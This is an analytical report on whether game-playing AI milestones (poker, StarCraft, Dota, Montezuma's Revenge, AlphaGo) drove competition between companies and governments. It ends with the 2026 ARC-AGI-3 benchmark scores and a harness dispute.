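Both teams were working on two-player no-limit hold'em. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Libratus project, told Financial Advisor that the game was "the main benchmark the community has settled on." Poker researchers already had an annual contest for their programs, so the leading groups knew one another's work well.

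They also disagreed about who had won. Amii's *DeepStack AI for Poker* (2017), a press release from the Alberta side, called DeepStack the first program to outplay human professionals at the game. Carnegie Mellon University called Libratus's win the first against the best human players. Both claims can be true. Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack team, conceded that Libratus had faced stronger players but questioned whether people are at their best after playing for nearly a month. DeepStack had also won by about three times as much as Libratus.

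That is certainly competition over credit, but the Carnegie Mellon team had changed its plans more than a year before DeepStack's result, because its previous program had lost to people. In April 2015 that program, Claudico, began a two-week match against four top professionals. It lost, although the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) reports that Claudico and its immediate predecessor had beaten all the best computer programs. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm and his students then scrapped Claudico and started again. They built Libratus for a rematch.

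The methods differed too. DeepStack used neural networks to estimate how good a situation was. Libratus used none, according to Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*. Libratus worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game in advance, then calculated a new one for the actual hand in the later stages, somewhat as DeepStack did. Two teams that had copied each other would probably have built more similar programs.

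The Alberta team may still have hurried its paper out because it knew the Libratus match was about to start, but there is no way to tell without a message or a draft schedule. In poker, the dates were close and there was a quarrel over who came first, but there is no clear sign that either team worked faster because of the other.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Researchers had been holding StarCraft contests every year since 2009. In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released software that let anyone train programs on StarCraft II, as Canaan and colleagues describe. The release gave other teams useful tools, which would be odd if DeepMind mainly wanted to succeed first. But DeepMind may still have had a competitive reason to share them, since a win counts for more when others have tried and failed.

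Tencent was one of the companies that worked on StarCraft II. In September 2018 it described two programs that beat the game's built-in opponent at its highest difficulty level 90% of the time. GamesBeat's *A look back at some of AI's biggest video game wins* reports that Tencent trained them on 80 machines and that they could compete with good amateurs in a restricted version of the game where both sides played the same alien race. Four months later DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals.

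The dates were close, but the levels of play were far apart, and neither company is on record as changing its plans because of the other. It is unsurprising that more than one large company was working on StarCraft, because the software was public and the target was well known.

OpenAI and DeepMind worked on different games that pose similar problems. Greg Brockman told VentureBeat that complex strategy games were the milestone "we … have all been working towards". With separate games, each company could be first at something, and no match could show which had the better methods.

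OpenAI's Dota system won one-on-one in August 2017, and OpenAI presented a five-player version in June 2018. That August, the five-player version won two games out of three against a team in the top 0.05% of players, then lost to professionals at the world championship. It beat the champions, OG, in April 2019, three months after DeepMind revealed AlphaStar. Altman was already planning a last Dota tournament in December 2018, before the AlphaStar announcement, which suggests the OG match was not a response to it. OpenAI might have heard rumours about AlphaStar, as Facebook apparently did about AlphaGo, but its released messages contain no sign of this.

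### Montezuma's Revenge

Three companies reported results on the same Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within about six months in 2018. In the game, released in 1984, an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid of 24 rooms. To earn the first points, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy, climb another ladder and pick up a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this sequence to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning fails at the game. A program that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from until it completes the whole sequence by chance. DeepMind's deep Q-network scored zero after 200 million frames of play.

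Montezuma's Revenge became a shared target after *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a DeepMind paper, sorted Atari games by how hard they are to explore and put this game in the hardest group. The paper's method gave a game-playing program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The program averaged 3,700 points, while an average person scores about 4,750. Over the next two years, other researchers matched the program's score but clearly beat it only when they gave their programs human help.

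In May 2018 DeepMind released two papers that used such help. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained their program partly on recordings of an expert player. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) describes a program that earned extra reward for passing checkpoints taken from a video of someone playing. Each paper presents its program as the first to solve the game's first level. The two teams can't have been racing each other in secret, since the papers share an author and the YouTube paper thanks two of the other paper's authors.

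In July OpenAI announced that a program had scored 74,500 after learning from a single human demonstration. The program first practised from near the end of the demonstration, then from earlier and earlier points.

OpenAI's next result, in October, used no demonstrations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. The researchers trained one neural network to predict the output of another, which had random connections and was never trained. The first network's errors were small on scenes like those it had often seen and large on new ones, so the researchers used the size of the error as the bonus. Their program averaged 8,152 points and often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

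That is far below the May and July scores, but Burda and colleagues attempted a harder task. The demonstration-based programs could memorise a route because the game always responds to the same moves in the same way. In OpenAI's October work, the program's moves were sometimes repeated at random, which prevents this.

Uber announced a much higher score at the end of November. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued in *Go-Explore* that programs with novelty bonuses can lose track of promising places. A program that finds two unexplored areas may go into one, use up the bonuses along the way, and never return to the other. Their program kept a list of the situations it had reached. It picked one, returned to it without exploring on the way, and then explored from there. Once the program had found a good route, Uber trained a neural network to follow it reliably when the game behaved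 less predictably.

| Date | Team | Average score | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | DeepMind | 3,700 | None |
| May 2018 | DeepMind, Pohlen and colleagues | Completed the first level | Recordings of an expert |
| May 2018 | DeepMind, with YouTube videos | 58,175 in the revised paper; 37,233 without the game's own rewards | Videos of people playing |
| July 2018 | OpenAI | 74,500 (a high score, not an average) | One human demonstration |
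| October 2018 | OpenAI, Burda and colleagues | 8,152; best run 17,500 | None |
| November 2018, paper in January 2019 | Uber, Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,763; with facts about the game supplied, 666,474 and a best run above 18 million | Could return the game to an earlier state during training |

Uber's announcement set off a debate about whether it was fair to return the game to a saved state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged the debate and argued that this should be allowed in training as long as the final test is unpredictable. The rules therefore differed between rows of the table, and so did the meaning of "first". A team that couldn't claim the overall record could still claim the record for methods that didn't use demonstrations.

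These papers show that the companies followed one another's scores closely, but not that anyone sped up. Burda had published a large study of programs driven by curiosity earlier in 2018, and Jeff Clune, a senior author of Uber's paper, had co-written another paper on exploration in this game, so both teams were continuing their own lines of work. OpenAI could still have been responding to DeepMind's May papers, since five months would have been long enough. The July program is more likely to have been a response, because it used the same kind of help and OpenAI advertised its score as better than any previously published.

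### After a win

No other company was publicly preparing a machine for Jeopardy! during the five years IBM spent on Watson. This suggests that the publicity from beating famous people can be enough reason to build a game-playing machine. It also makes the other cases harder to interpret, since DeepMind and OpenAI might each have spent just as much on games without the other.

Teams behaved more consistently after a win. Facebook released Darkforest's code in 2016, and the program came second in a computer Go tournament that year. Tian's team returned to Go in 2018 with an open copy of AlphaZero's method, long after DeepMind had left the game. *Why Video Games Are Key to Better A.I* (Vanian, 2019) reported that, after beating OG, OpenAI planned to study how to train AI on less data. Brockman also said the company would need to raise billions of dollars.

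Canaan and colleagues describe the same shift across the field. Interest in video games as tests rose sharply after AlphaGo's results in 2016, because researchers needed a harder challenge than Go. This fits the steering account well, but it also fits the idea that companies were competing for headlines, since the second program to beat a champion gets very little attention.

Researchers kept using Montezuma's Revenge as a benchmark for years after it had left the news and companies had stopped competing to be first at it. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) used it to compare designs for novelty bonuses. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) used it to study how programs forget what they have learned, with an agent based on OpenAI's October 2018 method.

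### Who reacted to whom

| Case | Same target? | Did they know of each other? | Evidence that a team changed its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Moscow and Stanford, 1966–67 | Yes | Yes | Direct: one side challenged the other, though Stanford made only modest improvements |
| Go, Facebook and DeepMind, January 2016 | Yes | Yes | Indirect, and only about the timing of an announcement |
| Go, Chinese and Japanese teams after January 2016 | Yes, to match AlphaGo | Yes | Direct: public statements naming AlphaGo |
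| Poker, DeepStack and Libratus | Yes | Yes | None; close dates only |
| StarCraft II, Tencent and DeepMind | Yes | Probably | None; close dates only |
| Dota 2 and StarCraft II, OpenAI and DeepMind | No | Yes | None; OpenAI planned its last match before AlphaStar's debut |
| Montezuma's Revenge, DeepMind, OpenAI and Uber | Yes, under different rules | Yes | None direct; later papers compare scores with earlier ones |
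| *Jeopardy!*, IBM | No rival | – | – |

The blanks in the last column are weak evidence against racing because companies rarely publish their schedules. Nobody outside Facebook would have suspected a rushed announcement if the two posts had been a month apart. A lawsuit against DeepMind or Uber might uncover messages similar to those uncovered by Musk's lawsuit.

The positive cases are more informative, and they don't fit well with the economic models' prediction about capable, nearly level rivals. Facebook was a capable rival with far more money than any university, and there is no sign that it put many more people on Go after AlphaGo's win. The teams that publicly promised to catch up were in China and Japan, where Go has millions of players and a long professional tradition. Losing the game to a program from London may have mattered to them for reasons mostly unrelated to who had the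 best neural network.

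## How South Korea and China responded to AlphaGo

Governments reacted to AlphaGo more visibly than rival companies did. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, South Korea said it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI by 2020. On 20 July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

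Given these dates, AlphaGo could have caused a policy that would not otherwise have existed, brought forward one that officials were already preparing, or helped them justify one they already wanted. The first would be strong evidence that game milestones drive competition between governments. An announcement made a few weeks early would be much weaker evidence. Justification is harder to classify, because citing the match could have persuaded a president or finance ministry to provide money that officials would not otherwise have got.

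### How much of South Korea's money was new

President Park Geun-hye called South Korea "ironically lucky", because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. Newspapers were already using the phrase "AlphaGo shock". A day earlier, Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *The AlphaGo shock* had demanded a long-term national plan and complained that government and industry still underestimated software.

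Headlines like that gave the president good reason to announce a large number quickly, and most of the 1 trillion won pledged was money the government was going to spend anyway. The clearest account is *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on priorities for AI investment by 이, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates research spending. Starting from the government's 2016 AI research budget of 135.2 billion won, the paper projects that spending would reach 166.4 billion in 2020, for a total of 744.1 billion over the five years. The pledge could therefore include only about 260 billion won of additional spending, roughly a quarter of the total.

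One trillion won over five years averages 200 billion won a year, which is 48% more than the 2016 budget but only 34% more than the government was already likely to spend. The smaller increase is still substantial, and these figures don't rule out AlphaGo as the reason for it.

The totals also depend on what counts as AI. More than a third of the 2016 budget, 47.6 billion won, went to brain science and brain engineering. Machine learning, the field that produced AlphaGo, got 2.9 billion, or about 2%. Experts surveyed for the paper ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology, and the paper recommended it as one of the main uses for the extra money. Even a tenth of the extra 260 billion would have more than doubled the 18.9 billion won projected for machine learning over the five years. AlphaGo could therefore have changed what South Korean researchers worked on much more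 than it changed the total budget, as the steering account predicts.

The pledge almost immediately set ministries and companies competing for the research money, and some relabeled existing projects as AI. In August 2016 the government chose AI as one of five national growth engines and approved a project worth 768 billion won. That sum may overlap with the trillion won originally pledged, so adding the two could overstate the total.

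### What officials were already preparing

South Korea had a state AI programme aimed at winning a quiz well before AlphaGo became known there. In May 2013 the science ministry announced that the country's quiz champion in 2017 would be a computer. The state electronics institute, ETRI, built a question-answering program called Exobrain, which beat human contestants at a quiz in November 2016. According to ETRI (2016), Exobrain took six to seven seconds to answer and got some questions wrong because it had not yet learned about the subject. The programme's goal looks very similar to IBM's 2011 win at *Jeopardy!*, so that earlier milestone may have had some influence on it.

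Exobrain then became part of the response to AlphaGo. In May 2016 the South Korean government added AI to its list of strategic technology industries. Kim, a reporter for the trade paper ETNews, wrote that the government planned to introduce Exobrain and an image-understanding project called Deep View in 2018. Both were already in development.

Proposals for a broader policy were also circulating. One of them, *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* (김, 2016), recommended long-term basic research, better coordination between public bodies and more training. 김, who worked at ETRI, submitted it on 15 February, three weeks before the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had already announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, so the proposal isn't entirely free of AlphaGo's influence, but it came before the shock that Park described.

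The best evidence about the timing of South Korea's response comes from the week of the match. On 14 March, with one game left to play, China News Service relayed Korean reports that the science ministry had set up a five-person team for the AI industry. The team had started work the previous week, as AlphaGo was winning its first games, so the ministry had probably decided to create the team before it knew the result of the match. A senior official said that AlphaGo's wins had made the government think hard about AI policy. The ministry was due to publish a large plan for the industry in April, but it published one on 17 March.

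ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, from the same week, reports that the science ministry had "decided to speed up its work" and would support a new AI research institute that companies would set up in the first half of the year. The trade ministry held its own meeting on 14 March and said it would raise its annual funding for AI research on robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. The increase of about 7 billion won a year is small but specific, and the newspaper described AlphaGo as the likely trigger for government investment.

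AlphaGo very probably brought the announcement forward by at least two weeks. Whether it also increased the spending matters more, but neither of these reports gives a total for the national plan, so the trillion won could have been in the draft for months or added in the last few days before the announcement. If officials raised the sum after Lee Sedol lost, the match caused some of the spending; otherwise, it affected only the timing of the announcement.

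Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, remembered a bigger change. He said in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that investing in AI had become a popular government "catchphrase" after the match and that officials hadn't paid it much attention before. His account is hard to reconcile with an existing budget of 135 billion won a year, unless he meant that senior politicians, rather than research agencies, had paid little attention. The tiny allocation for machine learning also gives his account some support. Sung and Hwang (2017) write in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* that the match made terms such as "artificial intelligence" familiar to the public.

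Factors other than AlphaGo may also explain South Korea's AI plans. In January 2016, the World Economic Forum in Davos made the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a supposed new era of production based on AI and data, its main topic. South Korean officials took up the phrase enthusiastically, and the title of the government's longer-term plan, published in December 2016, presented the plan as a response to the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The South Korean state also had a long history of directing technology. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) describes the country's AI policy as a "well-worn playbook" that goes back to its first five-year economic plan in 1962.

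South Korean companies had also started turning to AI before the match. LG renamed one of its laboratories the "intelligence" laboratory early in 2016, and Samsung had invested in American start-ups working on AI and robots. McFaul and colleagues found that private investment in South Korean AI companies has risen almost every year since 2014, two years before the match.

### The institute and later spending

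The most visible part of the March announcement was the research institute, which the science ministry called a "pivot" for the country's AI research. Samsung, LG Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor agreed to found it, and each planned to contribute about 3 billion won, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. Their contributions would total about 18 billion won, less than 2% of the government's headline figure. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* quotes the ministry as promising to finance the institute's core projects once the companies had set it up.

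The institute opened in October 2016, according to SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. This was at least three months later than the ministry had hoped in March, so the urgency of that week did not last. What happened to the new institute afterwards is unclear. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, a company database entry, describes an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute founded in South Korea in 2016 as a start-up with 14 employees. If this is the same body, it became something much smaller than the centre of a national research effort.

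Spending on AI continued after Park left office, though later governments gave other reasons for it. A later plan allotted 2.2 trillion won to AI research and aimed to train 5,000 specialists by 2022. OpenGov Asia presented this plan as a response to funding for regional and international competitors, and compared it with a 100 billion yuan fund in the Chinese city of Tianjin. A national AI strategy followed in 2019, and another programme put more state money into AI in 2020. This looks more like competition between governments than the 2016 announcement does, but by then South Korea was reacting to other countries' budgets rather than to AlphaGo.

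### China's "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee makes the strongest version of the claim about China, calling AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and prompted the United States to create NASA the following year. In his account, a foreign machine beat the best players at a game the Chinese had invented, and the Chinese government responded with a national effort to catch up in AI and take the lead.

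Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, cites two professors who had advised on the plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. The *New York Times* had reported their views without naming them. They also described a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Ding himself calls AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol a turning point in how China saw AI.

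The two professors' remarks are the best evidence for AlphaGo's influence on the Chinese plan. Unlike Kai-Fu Lee's readers, the professors had talked to the officials involved. But academics who help write a national plan for their own field benefit from a story in which the country suddenly recognized the field's importance, and a remark to a newspaper doesn't show what the officials wrote to each other.

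If either match prompted China's plan, it was Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 rather than Ke Jie's in May 2017. The plan came out soon after Ke Jie lost, but it was completed on 8 July 2017, according to the State Council's text, six weeks after his last game. It covers schools, courts, farms, hospitals, chips, brain science and the army, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. No government could have started and agreed on such a broad plan in six weeks. Ke Jie's defeat may still have affected its wording or release date.

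The order of events makes even the earlier match a doubtful cause.

| Date | Event | Timing relative to the matches |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's Internet+ Action Plan includes support for leading AI companies | Eight months before Lee Sedol's match |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year plan for Internet+ and AI | Two months after Lee Sedol's match |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 research "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI | Four months after Lee Sedol's match |
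| October 2016 | The United States publishes a national AI research strategy | Seven months after Lee Sedol's match |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a 16th megaproject | Three months before Ke Jie's match |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan | Two months after Ke Jie's match |

A megaproject is a large national research programme with substantial funding, so it is a better sign of priorities than a speech. Four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, Chinese officials announced 15 megaprojects and none was for AI, which is odd if the defeat made them rethink their AI strategy at once. They may have settled the list before March. But they added AI only after the United States had published its AI strategy, and Ding found evidence that Chinese officials used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point for their own. The dates fit a reaction to the American strategy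 at least as well as a reaction to AlphaGo.

### What is in the Chinese plan

The State Council's full text, translated into English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), does not mention Go, AlphaGo or DeepMind, but it contains a great deal about rivalry. The State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and says that the main developed countries are issuing strategies, competing for talent and trying to take the lead. It wants China to build a "first-mover advantage" and lists the country's weaknesses, including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

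The plan probably does mention AlphaGo's method, in a box listing topics for basic research. The translation lists "deep intensive learning" among other topics under the sixth of eight headings. This is almost certainly deep reinforcement learning, since the Chinese word for "reinforcement" can also mean "intensify". The method would presumably have been more prominent if AlphaGo had been the plan's main inspiration.

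AlphaGo may have influenced the Chinese state plan even though the plan doesn't name it. Such a plan would be unlikely to credit a foreign company's publicity event, even if the event had frightened the people drafting it. The omission does show that officials didn't use the match as a public justification in the plan, as Park did in Seoul. They could still have used it in private to get the attention of senior leaders.

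*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by the plan's translators, explains the plan without reference to Go. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law and technology policy, places it in a tradition of central planning. Party leaders identify a main problem for the current period, in this case that the economy is not productive enough to meet people's needs, and officials derive a long list of smaller problems from it. Since the time of Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the late 1970s, the party has looked to science and technology to solve many of these, and AI was the latest addition.

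Creemers also rejects the comparison with the space race, though he means the Moon landing rather than Sputnik. He says sending someone to the Moon and back was a simple, clear goal, whereas the AI plan resembles a "Santa's list", with some passages included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. The plan fits this description well, since it asks for smart fisheries and better pension management. A government in shock might be expected to pick something it could win instead, such as a match against AlphaGo.

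Two of his co-authors, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, point to the science ministry's bureaucratic interest in the plan. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan connected AI with almost every other major science programme and created a new office inside the ministry. If they are right, science officials had their own reasons to promote AI, and AlphaGo would have been useful to them whether or not it had changed their minds.

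### The companies were already spending

Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich also argued, in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), that the government was following private investment that was already well under way. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in AI long before the plan. In November 2017 the government named these three and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, as a "national team". It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. All four companies were already working in these areas, and Triolo and Goodrich suspected that officials wanted to take the credit.

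The state had also funded related research through two older programmes, 863 for applied research and 973 for basic research. Local governments also acted before the national plan appeared, with Tianjin announcing a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Ding calls it a common myth that the 2017 plan was the start of China's AI planning, and argues that the expected economic benefits were the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI.

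Ding calls AlphaGo a turning point and also traces the plan to earlier programmes, and both can be true. Engineers and ministries can spend years on proposals that senior leaders never read, and a televised defeat could have persuaded those leaders to read them. In that case AlphaGo would have affected priorities without adding any ideas to the plan. It also might not have been necessary, since the American strategy or a new product from Baidu might have had the same effect a year later.

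Whatever prompted China's plan, Elon Musk treated it as another reason for OpenAI to change course, and South Korea's later spending was partly a response to China's. A game milestone might therefore contribute to a race indirectly, by leading one government to publish a plan that alarms others. But each step is uncertain, especially whether AlphaGo led China to publish its plan.

### Comparing countries

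Comparing countries where Go matters with countries where it doesn't would be a better test of AlphaGo's influence than any one country's timeline. SPRi's list of national AI policies from 2016 allows a rough comparison. Japan set up a council for AI strategy in April, China issued its Internet+ and AI plan in May, and the United States published two reports in October and a third in December. Few Americans play Go and no American champion had lost to AlphaGo, yet the US government was preparing a strategy in the same year. General progress in AI, of which AlphaGo was one example, seems a more natural explanation for so many plans at once.

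The timing slightly supports the view that AlphaGo prompted governments to act, because South Korea, Japan and China moved within about two months of the match and the United States took seven. But four countries are far too few to show a pattern, and a council that opened in April must have been in preparation earlier. American officials also knew about AlphaGo, so the United States can't show what a government would have done without it. The three East Asian countries had other reasons to act early, including large electronics industries and a tradition of state planning.

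A serious study would need AI research budgets for perhaps 20 or 30 countries, starting several years before 2016 and using one definition of AI throughout. Researchers could then test whether spending rose faster after the match in countries with many Go players than in countries with similar industries but few players. Keeping to one definition would be the hard part, because if ministries elsewhere relabelled their projects as South Korea's did, reported AI spending would jump even where the work had not changed.

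### Documents that would settle it

The most useful document on South Korea would be a draft of the March 2016 strategy written before the match began on 9 March. If the draft already contained the trillion won, AlphaGo affected only the strategy's timing and presentation. If it contained 750 billion, the match probably accounts for most of the other 250 billion. The science ministry's budget requests for 2017, from before and after the match, would show whether the finance ministry agreed to anything it had previously refused. The accounts for 2017 to 2020 would show whether the extra money arrived.

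For China, the main decision to examine is the addition of AI to the megaprojects in February 2017, because it committed the state to AI months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the project, and someone must have written a case for it. If the first draft dates from 2015, the proposal owed nothing to AlphaGo. A memo from spring 2016 that cited Lee Sedol's defeat would support the two professors, while one from November 2016 with the American strategy attached would suggest that Chinese officials were responding to the United States instead.

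## Whether game benchmarks still move the leading developers

In July 2026, after its newest model scored 7.8% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI investigated the score, reran the test in its own way and published the results. It could reasonably have ignored the score. The leading AI companies now have paying customers, which DeepMind and OpenAI mostly lacked when they worked on Go and Dota 2, and few people cancel a subscription because a chatbot is bad at puzzles.

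### What the player sees and does

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 short games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid anything that resembles an existing video game.

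An AI model receives the grid as text, along with little more instruction than that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to experiment. It might press a key, see a square move, guess that the square is its own piece, and then test what happens when the piece touches something. The first level of each game is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

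Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. ARC Prize tests companies' models over the internet on another 55, the semi-private set, and relies on the companies not to keep the data. It reserves the last 55 for a Kaggle contest, where entries run offline. Scores on the public set are the weakest evidence because developers can study those games in advance.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores a system by how many actions it takes compared with people who are also new to the game. Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline. The system's score for the level is

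(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²,

with a cap a little above the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. The final score is the average over all the games.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level of a five-level game. A model finishes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is

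(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 = 0.1125, or about 11%.

Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, a modest improvement in play can raise the score sharply. A model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the baseline would score about 11%. If it cut that to one and a half times as many, its score would rise to 44%.

Most people wouldn't score 100% either. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored about 48% on the public set.

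### Scores from March to December 2026

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for preserving a model's hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Setting Astra to think harder made the Standard test cheaper because the model then needed fewer actions.

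Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for these scores, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December, says both were obtained with the Provider Adapter. The table's Standard scores from October onwards also come from this report. ARC Prize ran all the tests itself, using games outside the public set.

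| Date | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (harness not labelled) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

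Anthropic leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, while OpenAI is slightly ahead with the Provider Adapter, so each company would rather advertise a different figure. The summer and autumn scores in the Standard column may not be exactly comparable. OpenAI complained that the July harness dropped a model's older messages, whereas ARC Prize says the Standard harness lets a model keep its chosen notes throughout a game.

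### OpenAI disputes its score

OpenAI published its complaint on 29 July, five days after Claude Opus 5 took the record with nearly four times Sol's score. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's researchers examined some of Sol's attempts and saw that it spent a long time reasoning about each move but made little progress. OpenAI credited ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of those two earlier models' failures, with inspiring this analysis.

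They blamed ARC Prize's harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and Sol lost track of what it had already tried.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output shrank to about a sixth. With the two settings, Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

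The technology site The Decoder covered this under the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores aren't comparable because Sol's is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones, and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. In April the ARC Prize Foundation described the private games as much harder than the public ones, but its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

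OpenAI had a reasonable grievance. The Decoder reports that the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. Chollet replied that a harness built to solve the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were, if ARC Prize reported them and their cost. He also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, so the company was paying attention to this benchmark before it complained in public.

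In April the foundation planned to publish official scores without any harness, arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help. By September it was also publishing Provider Adapter scores. OpenAI's objection, or the private discussions before it, probably contributed to that change. If so, the dispute's clearest effect was to change how the benchmark's scores are reported.

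### Whether the game changed the models

The two settings changed how OpenAI ran the test but did not change the model. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a leading developer cares how it scores at a game, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built anything differently. The response also took few resources, since two employees signed the post and a full set of test runs costs tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also had a product to defend, as it ended the post by advising software developers to use its newer interface with both settings turned on.

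GPT-6 Astra is a more interesting case because it scored much higher. It came out five weeks after the complaint, almost certainly too soon for OpenAI to have planned and trained a large model in response. But OpenAI had known about the benchmark since March at the latest, so it had time to add similar games to the final stages of training.

OpenAI has trained on this kind of test before. In December 2024 its model o3 set a record on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, in which the player sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that OpenAI had trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much it had helped. OpenAI staff denied having made a special version for the test. Sam Altman presented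 the result with ARC Prize at the last of the "12 Days of OpenAI" events.

That is a documented but small training choice involving a benchmark. The foundation published those puzzles for training, and a few hundred of them would be a very small part of a large model's training.

Later signs are harder to interpret. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, the foundation noticed that the model referred to colours by the numbers used in ARC's files, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the numbering. ARC material was evidently well represented in Gemini's training data. Copies of the puzzles are easy to find online, and the foundation suspected that leading models had been trained on many similar ones, "either incidentally or intentionally".

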